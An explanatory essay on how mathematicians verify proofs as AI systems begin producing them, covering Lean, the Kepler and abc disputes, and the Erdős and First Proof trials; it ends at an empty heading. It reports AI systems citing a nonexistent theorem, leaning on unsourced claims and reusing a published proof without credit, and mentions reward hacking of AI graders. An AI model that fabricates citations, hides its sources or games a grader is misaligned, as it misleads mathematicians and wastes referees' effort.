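# Human oversight of AI-generated mathematics and the verification bottleneck

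## How a mathematical result is checked

Mathematicians accept a claim only with a proof, which others check before relying on it. Finding proofs used to be slow enough that checking could more or less keep up. In 2026 AI systems began to prove new theorems, some of which answered famous open problems, and in October OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts at once. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes a general feeling among mathematicians that AI reasoning went through a "phase transition" within eight or nine months. This raises the question of whether people can still check and understand what these systems prove. A valid proof may settle a slightly different question from the one people asked, and a theorem that nobody understands gives the next researcher little to build on. If only a company and its software can judge which results hold and which deserve attention, mathematicians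 no longer control the direction of their own field.

### What counts as a proof

A proof is an argument that a statement must be true, given what mathematicians already accept. For example, mathematicians would accept the following as a complete proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2k and 2m, where k and m are whole numbers. Their sum is 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which is also twice a whole number.

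Under the strict definition, which David Hilbert gave about a century ago, a proof is a list of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies the new statement". Nesterov (2026), a doctoral student at Stanford, restates this definition in *Can AI truly prove anything?* and knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit a paper in that form. Mathematicians write their papers in prose with equations, skip steps that a specialist could fill in, and quote earlier theorems without repeating the proofs.

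Proofs written in prose are reliable mostly because of the people who read them, the geometer William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He thought people were rather poor at checking formal correctness but quite good at sensing where an argument might be weak. He estimated that getting a computer program to run at all takes a standard of correctness a couple of orders of magnitude higher than the one mathematicians apply to proofs. He still trusted proofs, because specialists think hard about the ideas and can question each other. As an example, he gave Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts came to believe because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The experts were right about the theorem, but the first version of the proof had a serious gap that Wiles and Richard Taylor took about a year to close.

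### From draft to textbook

The author checks the result first. After Thurston finished proving one of his hardest theorems, he spent a lot more effort looking for difficulties and testing the result against independent information. The author then posts a preprint, a draft that anyone can read online before a journal has judged it, and gives talks at seminars. Thurston estimated that members of a subfield could generally follow a significant new proof in an hour's talk and read the 15- or 20-page paper in a few hours or days. People outside the subfield need far longer.

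Refereeing is the official step in checking a result. An editor sends the paper to independent experts, who judge whether it is correct, new and important enough for the journal. These referees are volunteers and get little credit, as Terence Tao, a Fields medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, points out in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026).

Peer review of a mathematical paper is slow. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithm Improves Peer Review Process* (2026) cites a 2017 figure of 13 weeks for a journal's average first response across all academic fields, and *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) puts mathematics among the slower fields. The London Mathematical Society's *BLMS and JLMS* (2025) reports on two general journals that the Society had deliberately tried to speed up. The median time to a first decision in 2025 was 29 days at its Bulletin and 38 days at its Journal,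 probably because many first decisions are rejections that need no full report. Papers that the Journal accepted took 265 days from submission to acceptance, down from 321. At the small journal Communications in Mathematics, the median was 102 days, according to its *Statistics*. An author can therefore expect to wait between three months and a year, and sometimes much longer.

Referees miss some mistakes. Rothgang (2026) remarks in *Introduction to Mathlib* that new papers may contain mistakes, which mathematicians find when they try to reuse the results. The slowest stage is a result's entry into textbooks. By then, people have restated the result in its natural generality, found a better proof than the first, and connected it to related results. Tao calls this canonicalization and considers it the most valuable part of the process. It is also a severe test of correctness, because many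 people have worked through the argument for their own purposes.

### A theorem in Lean

A proof assistant takes over the line-by-line part of this checking. The user writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language, and software checks every step. Mathematicians call this translation formalization. Lean, which dates from 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), is the proof assistant behind most of the AI results of 2026. Here is the claim about even numbers in Lean:

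```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as even if there is some k with n = 2k. The theorem's name comes next, followed by its statement that for natural numbers a and b, if a is even (hypothesis `ha`) and b is even (`hb`), then a + b is even. Everything after the first `by` is the proof. The two `obtain` lines extract from the hypotheses a k with a = 2k and an m with b = 2m. The last line gives k + m as the number whose double is a + b and uses `omega`, a built-in routine for simple whole-number equations, to do the arithmetic.

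Nobody has to trust `omega`, because it produces a detailed proof that Lean then checks with its kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines the kernel as a program with only the minimum machinery for building and checking statements in Lean's logic. Other programs can repeat the check. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, compares about three dozen checkers on valid proofs they should accept and invalid ones they should reject. Lean's official kernel gets all 247 scored cases right. It needs about 11 minutes of processor time to check a formal proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow, whereas a referee would need months to check a paper that is at all difficult. Kernels are software and can have bugs. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records a July fix for a flaw that could let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted.

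The kernel establishes that a conclusion follows from axioms, so a reader has to know which axioms the proof used. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three, which roughly let a user treat two statements as equal when each implies the other, pick a member from any nonempty collection, and treat objects as equal after grouping them by a chosen relation. Lean's *Axioms* gives an example in which adding a false statement as an axiom lets a user prove that 2 = 5.

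The placeholder `sorry` works in much the same way. A user types it in place of a missing step, such as the last line above, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. This is useful for planning a long proof before filling in the pieces. Internally, though, `sorry` is an axiom that proves anything. Lean's editor still puts its check marks beside a theorem if the `sorry` is in another theorem that the proof relies on. The command `#print axioms` reveals such a gap by listing every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or indirectly. A formal certificate is a proof that the kernel accepts with no steps left unproved.

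Most people build on Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, rather than starting from a blank file as the toy example does. In August 2026 it held 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions by Rothgang's count. About 770 people have contributed to it. Sixty people review the contributions, and only 28 of these reviewers can accept them.

Formalizing a proof by hand takes from a few weeks to more than a year, according to Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*. AI has cut this time sharply. In early 2026, Math Inc.'s system Gauss wrote 200,000 lines of Lean in three weeks to verify Maryna Viazovska's theorems on the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Panidapu quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who credits Mathlib and earlier human work on the right definitions for making that possible. Rothgang's list of notable projects includes two cases, from before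 such systems, in which people finished a formal proof of a new result before the journal's referee had reported. Most working mathematics is still written in informal prose, as OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026) notes.

### Three questions about a result

A proof assistant's kernel can check more reliably than any referee whether each step follows. As Tao puts it, the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on the author's reputation or diligence. This matters a lot for AI-written proofs, because the reader has no author to question and no track record to go by.

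Statement fidelity is whether a formal statement means what people intended. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates this from validity. In the toy theorem, deleting `2 *` from the definition would make a number even whenever it equals some number k, which is true of every number. The same proof would still work and the theorem would keep its name, but it would be worthless. This mistake is easy to notice in a one-line definition, but research statements rest on many layers of definitions and can go wrong in subtler ways.

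The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as code that might mislead on purpose, and it recommends checking such code with a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. The tool then builds the proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The manual lists human error in writing the statement among the things this procedure cannot catch, so someone who knows the subject has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. This is still much less work than reading the proof, particularly when the definitions come from Mathlib, where experts have already reviewed them.

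Checking a result includes judging whether it is new and important. Judging novelty partly means searching the literature, which AI tools help with, although Tao finds that AI-written papers often fail to place a result among earlier ones. Importance depends on what mathematicians want to know and why, so people in the field have to judge it. Tao can imagine journals using AI to screen out papers with missing attribution or incoherent writing, but he does not think it can replace human referees. In his May 2026 Stanford talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, he warned against relying on AI graders as the main defense because of reward hacking, in which a system learns to satisfy the grader without doing the task.

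### Generation, verification and digestion

In the same talk, Tao split problem-solving into three stages. Generation is finding a complete proof. Verification is making sure it has no errors. Digestion is understanding the main ideas, how they connect to earlier work, how one might have come up with them, and what further questions they raise.

Until about a year before the talk, generating, verifying and digesting a proof were all hard, and people did most of the work in each. Someone who spent months finding a proof had usually verified and digested much of it in the process, so the profession could reward finding proofs and still get most of the other work done. AI has since sped up generation and verification, but Tao thinks digestion is no faster. He calls a verified proof that nobody can explain two-thirds of a proof, and his test for digestion is whether someone can give a talk on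 the proof and take questions. In his August essay, he says that a result should stay unpublished, even with a formal certificate, if its authors cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

Tao imagines a million lines of tangled Lean code that prove the classification of finite simple groups (a theorem listing the basic building blocks of finite symmetry) but explain nothing. He grants that having such a proof would be better in some sense than not having it. But mathematicians reward whoever is first, so once a machine has proved a theorem, far fewer people will volunteer to write a proof that others can learn from.

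Tao expects AI to get better at explaining, but he argues that writing can be too smooth. Where a human author struggled, the text usually shows it, in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn to slow down there. Tao bases this largely on his own experience of struggling through the papers of the analyst Jean Bourgain, and a patient AI tutor might well help readers notice the hard parts in other ways. His stronger argument is that a community absorbs a result only as fast as its members learn it, and the author's tools cannot do that learning for them.

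Thurston had made the same argument three decades earlier. He thought mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that a theorem is wasted if nobody else learns it. As a young man he proved many dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years people were advising each other to stay out of the field, and graduate students stopped studying it. Thurston blamed papers that newcomers could not understand and a credit system that left others little to gain, rather than a shortage of good questions. This is one man's recollection, but all these theorems came from one person, and his proofs were sound. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he sent course notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people.

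Thurston was also defending himself, which *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) says readers often forget. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited his work as an example in a paper critical of speculative mathematics. Their reply to him, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, praised his account but complained that he had avoided their main concern, which was honest labeling of what authors had proved and full proofs in the written record. In 1994 both sides could expect to get most of what they wanted from the same paper, because whoever wrote out a reliable proof generally understood it. Thurston called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the present, but they are now within reach. An AI-written proof with a formal certificate can give Jaffe and Quinn their reliable record without giving anyone the understanding Thurston wanted.

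The verification bottleneck occurs when results arrive faster than qualified people can check them. Lean relieves part of it by checking that the steps of a proof are valid, but experts still have to read the statements and judge what the results are worth. Tao expects queues at every stage: proofs waiting to be verified, verified proofs waiting for a readable write-up, readable papers waiting for referees, and published results waiting to be worked into textbooks. Even before modern AI, journals were short of willing referees, and major proofs had been getting longer and more specialized for years.

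## Four colours, Kepler and abc: earlier proofs that referees could not fully check

The four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ, was the first famous theorem whose proof depended on a computer. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. They listed small arrangements of countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed, for each arrangement, that one could replace it with something smaller, colour the smaller map with four colours, and turn the result into a four-colouring of the original. This contradicts the assumption that the original needs a fifth colour, so no such map exists.

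Gamburd (2026) recounts in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that the computer had to check nearly two thousand arrangements for the four-colour proof. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether a proof was still a proof if no mathematician had surveyed it in full. Haken told the 1978 International Congress in Helsinki that the computer could print all the logical steps, "perhaps on 30,000 pages; but who wanted to see it?" He distinguished those steps from the demonstration that people read, and Gamburd agrees that people understood the strategy and left only tedious work to the machine.

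Readers could object that the program might have bugs, since nobody could repeat the calculation by hand, and that even a correct calculation gives little idea why four colours are enough. Georges Gonthier's 2005 formalization in the proof assistant Coq settled the first objection, because it covered the case checks as well as the reasoning around them. The formal proof also works through a long list of cases, so the second objection remains.

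### Twelve referees for the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. The Annals of Mathematics, one of the most prestigious journals in the field, had asked Hales for the paper. The journal received 250 pages of conventional argument and over 3 gigabytes of code and data, according to the online magazine Plus.

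The proof reduces the problem from infinitely many balls to one ball and its near neighbours. Hales and Ferguson described the neighbours in any possible counterexample by a graph, a set of dots joined by lines. A computer listed every graph that met their conditions, and other programs then ruled the graphs out one at a time, mostly by replacing complicated conditions with simpler, looser ones that already contradict each other. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, give a toy example with the conditions x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. If we write y for x², then y is at least 4, so x + y is at least 6, which contradicts the first condition. The real proof needs thousands of such calculations and computer proofs of many inequalities in up to six variables.

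The Annals assigned twelve referees to the Kepler proof. Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* reports that after four years they put their confidence in it at 99%, though part of the computer work was still unchecked. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), Hales recalls that the referees "became exhausted and quit". Jeffrey Lagarias later wrote that they had checked many specific assertions in detail and found them "essentially correct in every case". In other words, they had tested samples and come to trust the rest. The Annals printed the paper in 2005 without full certification, and the complete proof came out in another journal in 2006, nearly eight years after submission.

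The editors also issued a rule for such papers, which is still on the *Editorial Board* page of Annals of Mathematics. The journal will consider computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important" theorems. Referees check the human part in the traditional way. They might not check the computer part line by line, but they examine what the authors did to prevent errors. Examples include repeating calculations, using interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it so that rounding errors cannot invalidate the result, and writing "transparent surveyable code". Code is surveyable if anyone interested can easily confirm that it "is essentially operating as claimed". The journal prints the human part and keeps the code and its output online.

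Tymoczko had asked whether anyone could survey the proof, whereas the Annals asks only whether someone could survey the program, and the word "essentially" loosens even that requirement. This was a sensible compromise for a journal that wanted to print an important theorem, but it left nobody vouching for the whole argument. The London Mathematical Society's policy uses the same phrase. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) ask that independent researchers be able to examine all relevant calculations, but don't require anyone to do so.

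### Flyspeck

Hales had already announced Flyspeck in January 2003, a project to formalize the whole proof, both text and programs. He admits that he began it out of frustration and wanted to bypass the referees. Teams in Munich, Hanoi and Pittsburgh did most of the work, and the official account has 22 authors. They finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years and about half a million lines of code. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours. The inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours on a cloud service, and a second run at Radboud University gave identical results.

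The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious error was in the most technically difficult part of the written argument, and Hales and five colleagues repaired it in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). The team also found a bug in the program that had listed the graphs, though by luck the original calculation had never triggered it. The referees' 99% certainty therefore looks about right. The theorem was true and the proof could be repaired, but the published version contained a serious error that years of refereeing had not removed.

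Flyspeck did not certify that published version. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to divide space into pieces, and Hales rebuilt the proof around it. Each week Hales asked himself whether revising the mathematics or formalizing the existing text would help more, and until shortly before the end he chose revision. He and his colleagues say they cannot vouch for the original proof or its code. The rewritten proof filled a book, and one of its inequalities helped solve two other open problems in geometry. Flyspeck produced a good deal of new understanding, most of it from people reworking the argument so that they could formalize it.

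### The abc conjecture

The Kepler referees knew what they had to check but could not check all of it. Mathematicians have struggled even to agree on what the argument is in Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture.

The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers with a + b = c that have no common factor. If d is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, then d is usually much bigger than c. For 8 + 9 = 17, the primes are 2, 3 and 17, so d is 102. But d is sometimes smaller than c, as in 1 + 8 = 9, where d is 6. The conjecture says that, for any fixed power greater than 1, c is bigger than d raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

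In August 2012 Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, released four long papers setting out what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which has its own vocabulary and builds on a large body of his earlier work. Three months later O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that an author has to convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to work out the proof for themselves. According to the history in Project LANA's interim report on IUT theory (2026), colleagues tried to help by writing surveys and running workshops in Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford, but many outside experts still could not tell which points they needed to check.

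In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They left convinced that it fails in the third paper, between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, where Mochizuki derives the inequality that is supposed to lead to abc. As they read it, the step compares two quantities that live on separate copies of the real number line, so the copies first have to be matched. Scholze and Stix drew the matchings as a hexagon of arrows and followed it both ways round. One route leaves numbers unchanged, while the other multiplies them by the average of the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on, up to a limit that depends on the setup. A correction large enough to reconcile the two routes would make the inequality too weak to prove abc. They wrote that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy".

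Mochizuki replied that his critics had merged objects that his theory keeps apart for good reason. He accepts that the mismatch arises if one works within a single system of addition and multiplication, but says that his proof doesn't do that. After long refereeing, his own institute's journal accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. The critics still saw the same gap in the published version. In 2023 a sponsor offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential defect in the proof.

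Project LANA, a group of a little over ten people, is trying to examine the argument with Lean. Its core members include Hoshi, along with Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who led an earlier project to formalize a difficult argument of Scholze's (ZEN University, *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification of IUT*, 2026). Lean could not help until someone had stated the argument precisely, so the group spent most of 2025 in intensive workshops trying to state the disputed step that way. In February 2026 it narrowed the problem to whether two constructions in the proof agree, allowing for certain ambiguities.

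Project LANA confirmed that Scholze and Stix's hexagon fails, but it thinks this does not by itself invalidate the proof, because Mochizuki means to compare two quantities on the same side of the link. By July 2026 the project had no proof that these quantities agree, and it gave no verdict on the theory. Many members believe that the original paper contains no proof that one could formalize, but the group could not fully agree on this.

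Mochizuki (2026), by contrast, calls the logic of the disputed step simple in *On the Formalization of IUT*, and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it. He complains that people won't study the papers until they trust the theory, but can't trust it until they have studied them. His group has written skeletal Lean code for the last part of the step, which he says records its logic beyond dispute. Project LANA welcomes the exchange but finds that the code still takes many pieces as given. If one of these assumes what the critics doubt, Lean can verify the rest without resolving the disagreement. Fourteen years after the papers came out, mathematicians still do not agree that the theory proves abc.

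### Belief as a social process

Computer scientists were arguing about whether machine-checked proofs could be trusted long before Flyspeck. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) discusses a 1979 paper by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis (two of whom returned to the subject in 2026). They argued that a theorem becomes reliable through a social process in which many people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it over the years. They concluded that formal proofs of program correctness cannot earn the same trust, because such proofs are long, mechanical and unreadable, so nobody puts them through this process.

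Flyspeck is strong evidence against that conclusion. Its half a million lines of formal proof give a better reason to believe the Kepler conjecture than twelve expert referees could. People do not have to read those lines because they can read the program that checks them. The kernel of HOL Light, the main proof assistant in Flyspeck, is only a few hundred lines long, and specialists have studied it closely. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, points out that mathematicians already have to trust tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, and asks why they should not trust some software too. Kallel and El Louadi defend the 1979 paper by arguing that only readers can make a proof trustworthy. As a claim about whether the steps are valid, this seems wrong, or at least out of date, because readers can scrutinize one small program and then rely on it for any number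 of proofs.

The abc dispute also poses a difficulty for the 1979 argument, from the opposite direction. Mochizuki's papers have been discussed in workshops, explained in surveys, challenged by determined critics and accepted by a journal, yet this social process has left mathematicians divided into two camps. They would learn something from a formal proof of the disputed step that they have not learned from years of discussion.

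De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had a stronger case about everything else that readers do with a proof. The kernel doesn't simplify an argument or teach it to anyone. Hales says that the Flyspeck team stated most lemmas only as generally as the project needed, and that the code needs more work before others can easily reuse it. One early part, the classification of graphs, badly needs rewriting. These problems make the proof harder to build on but no less certain.

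In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof about a program cannot guarantee what the hardware will do, because a derivation relates formal objects only to each other. It cannot show that a formal object matches what it represents outside the formal system. Kallel and El Louadi apply this to mathematical questions. To prove that a formal statement captures an informal question, one would first have to write the question formally, and someone could then ask whether that second version captures it. Statement fidelity therefore always depends on somebody's judgment.

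Even with better proof assistants, people still have to check that a formal statement expresses the intended theorem, and the Flyspeck team took this seriously. The team's formal statement of the Kepler conjecture is that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a constant c such that any sphere of radius r ≥ 1 around the origin contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of their centres. Dividing by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18, or about 74%, plus an error of c/r that vanishes as the sphere grows. A reader has to work this out and accept that c may depend on the packing, which makes the statement slightly weaker than one with a single constant for all packings. Hales and colleagues thought their greatest vulnerability was a statement they had translated by hand between two proof assistants. They tell auditors to ask whether the team formalized the right theorem.

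The team formally proved that its symbols for π, square roots, distance and so on have the expected properties. These proofs are useful evidence, but a person still has to recognize the properties as the right ones. That is quite easy for the Kepler conjecture, because the definitions fit on a page and any mathematician knows them. Fetzer's gap never closes completely, but a short statement in familiar terms can make it small enough that few people would worry.

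## The Erdős problems sweep and First Proof: what it costs to sort AI proofs

By the time Hales's team formalized the Kepler conjecture, mathematicians had known it for four centuries and agreed on what it meant. Most open problems have had far less attention. Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, left more than a thousand problems scattered through his papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them on ErdosProblems.com since 2023, and AI companies soon began using the collection as a test.

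Two trials in early 2026 recorded how much human work it took to separate good AI proofs from bad ones. In one, Google ran its system on Erdős's problems. In the other, a group of mathematicians called First Proof set questions from their own unpublished research. Later models do far better, so the success rates are out of date, but the work of sorting proofs has changed much less.

### From 700 problems to four new results

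In December 2025, Bloom's site marked 700 problems as open. The label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none, so it is weak evidence that a problem is hard, or even unsolved. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems the site had marked as open.

Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems in a week. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and includes a verifier, also working in prose, that tries to filter out bad proofs. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes what people then did with the output.

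The verifier passed 212 responses. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, reviewed these quickly and narrowed them to 27, accepting that some of their judgments would be rough. Specialists on the team read the 27 carefully and consulted outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new. In the final count, 12 of the 212 responses were too ambiguous to grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed, and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. For nine of those 13, the solution was already in the literature, and the other four seemed to be new.

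The team had 53 responses to sort for every new result, even after software had discarded more than two-thirds of the output. Nobody graded those 488 discarded responses, so the number of good proofs among them is unknown. The paper credits 18 of its 24 authors with mathematical contributions.

The team's experts thought that none of the four results amounted to a research paper, and that some were student exercises for anyone who knew the literature. The best was probably the solution to problem 1051, about whether certain rapidly converging sums are irrational. People and AI later extended that solution into a paper. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the early Erdős results in general as low-hanging fruit.

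AI systems soon moved on to harder problems. In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) reported that an agent working in Lean had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. That month, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had stood for 80 years. By October, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and released results on 372, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

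### Correct answers to the wrong question

Fifty of Aletheia's proofs were valid but mathematically empty, often because they relied on a reading that made the problem trivial. Most of these misreadings came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. For example, "convolution" can mean additive or Dirichlet convolution, both of which combine two sequences into a third. The nth term of an additive convolution uses pairs of positions that add up to n, while a Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to n. A proof about one usually doesn't apply to the other. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but Google had not given them to Aletheia, so the team could probably have avoided some of these misreadings.

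Other faults were in the problems themselves. Problem 75 asks about colouring an infinite network of points. Bloom's site had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but Erdős had left out a condition on the size of the network, although he had stated the problem correctly in 1982. Aletheia solved the problem as written, which was not trivial, and Feng and colleagues learned of the mistake only when they consulted outside experts.

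Finding out whether a result was new took even more persistence. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in an offhand remark, and its authors seem not to have known they had solved an Erdős problem. Aletheia found a simple counterexample to problem 397, and other people then found the same one with GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem turned out to be nearly identical to a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

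The count of new results peaked at nine. It fell as the team searched the literature, again when outside experts saw the solutions, and again after publication. Each reduction came from finding earlier work in the literature, and none came from a mistake in a proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a July survey, still gives an earlier count of five new solutions and eight known ones.

Feng and colleagues found that this last stage, checking the literature and the intended meaning of the problems, was the longest and hardest part of the project. They also read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to see whether it had copied the four solutions it seemed to have rediscovered. They found no sign of copying, but the model could still have absorbed an argument in training and reproduced it without credit, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". They add that people who say AI speeds up science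 tend to count the hours saved on successes and leave out the hours spent on failures. Their own paper lists the failures but not the hours spent on them.

Mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a proof was correct. Five of them graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051. An important step relied on "standard comparison theorems", which four graders accepted as common knowledge and the fifth marked as a gap. They could not settle this by discussion, so the paper prints a solution from a different run.

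A Lean proof would have settled that argument, and Lean would have rejected the 137 flawed proofs without anyone reading them, at least in areas where enough of the background is already formalized. Feng and colleagues say that formal verification cannot help with misread problems, missed literature or plagiarism. This is slightly too strong for misread problems, because someone who knew the site's conventions could have written formal statements that specified the meaning of "convolution" in advance. But a faithful formalization of problem 75 would have reproduced Erdős's mistake, and Lean does not search older papers for relevant remarks.

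### Unpublished questions

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these difficulties by design. It consists of ten questions, released in early February 2026. Each had come up in the research of one of the 11 authors, who had proved the answer in about five pages or less and had not put it online. The questions covered areas from number theory to numerical computing, and most were lemmas, intermediate steps in longer papers. The team first posted the answers in encrypted form, then published them on 13 February. Each question therefore came from a mathematician who knew what it meant and had an answer to it, and a model could not simply have found that answer online.

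Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might pose and solve only a few such questions a year, and nobody can reuse a question once it is public. Grading also takes expert effort, because a question may have several valid proofs or counterexamples, and an expert has to judge each answer on its merits instead of comparing it with the official one. The first round had no formal grading scheme, and anyone could take part.

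*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model seemed to get five of the ten problems right and Google's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Google's proofs. Together, the two systems solved as many as eight problems at least partly. In the team's own tests, the best public models had proved only two, and outsiders who built elaborate setups around such models added one more. Howlett writes that Google posted answers to all ten problems, but *RMA* (2026), which had experts grade round-one solutions blind, reports that Google released no solution for four.

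OpenAI employs professional mathematicians, but it initially misjudged its own attempt at problem 2, a question in representation theory. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that the company at first thought the attempt was likely correct, then concluded it was wrong after reading First Proof's official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

The errors in proofs like this are hard to catch because they differ from the ones people make. Howlett writes that models cite published results as if they were stronger than they are, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of First Proof said that nobody who understood the words in these proofs would make such mistakes. Thurston trusted experts to sense where an argument might be weak, but they learned to do this by reading human authors, who rarely make mistakes in the easy parts. The Toronto mathematician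 Daniel Litt told Howlett that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with their solutions.

Three months later, mathematicians still did not know whether some of the round-one solutions were correct, according to *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026). Only one solution had been checked in Lean. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in June the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams, another member of First Proof, could still say only that AI had solved around six to eight of the ten problems.

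Nobody outside the companies could tell how much help the models had received. Google said there had been no human intervention. OpenAI described "limited human supervision" in a passage quoted in siliconreckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, and said its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful.

### Referees who did not know the author

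For the second batch, First Proof ran the systems itself. Every entry had to be a program that anyone could run using publicly available models. Each program received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer with no human input. Four systems took part: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt per problem, and three harnesses, which are programs that call models many times and check or combine the answers. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) published the logs and costs along with the solutions in *First Proof Second Batch*. These rules made clear how much people had helped, but they also excluded unreleased models like those that may have done best in round one, so the two rounds' scores are not comparable.

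Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. They saw each solution under a random animal name such as Ocelot or Badger, so a company's reputation could not sway them. Two or three referees reported on each solution, and each referee received some research funding. Referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. When they were unsure how serious a mistake was, the editors asked whether they would trust another expert to fix it without checking the correction themselves, in which case the revisions counted as minor.

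The four systems produced 39 solutions to the ten problems, rather than 40, because a technical fault left one harness without an answer to one problem. The editors passed 17 solutions, rating 5 essentially flawless and 12 as needing minor revisions. Another 3 needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the other 19. ProofCouncil, a harness from Zurich and Aarhus, produced passing solutions to six problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a UCLA harness each did so for five, and a Princeton harness whose run had technical trouble did so for one. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

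One of the flawless solutions impressed the referees. It took a new approach to a question about a randomly disturbed heat equation and proved a stronger intermediate result than the human solution had. Other solutions took up a lot of expert time for little benefit. For a geometry problem by Larry Guth, ChatGPT deduced the result in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers, but the paper contains no such theorem. For a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of dependence, ProofCouncil's solution relied on a fact that was supposedly in the literature. The referees could not find it there but thought it was probably true, and they spent a long time working out how someone might prove it before rejecting the solution.

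Abouzaid and colleagues say the systems tended to explain routine steps in great detail and hard ones only briefly. A referee can cope with this by skimming the easy parts and concentrating on the hard ones, as long as the citations are accurate. Often they were not, so referees also had to check the sources.

Richard Schwartz's problem was a variant of his own theorem that a paper Möbius band, a strip joined end to end with a half twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof. Two of them never cited it, though they kept his labels for the parts of the figure. One referee found it "pretty shocking" that his paper was missing from a bibliography that cited others on the subject. All three solutions still passed, because the rules required a rating of minor revisions or better for any correct and comprehensible solution, however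 bad its writing or citations.

### Expert readings per accepted solution

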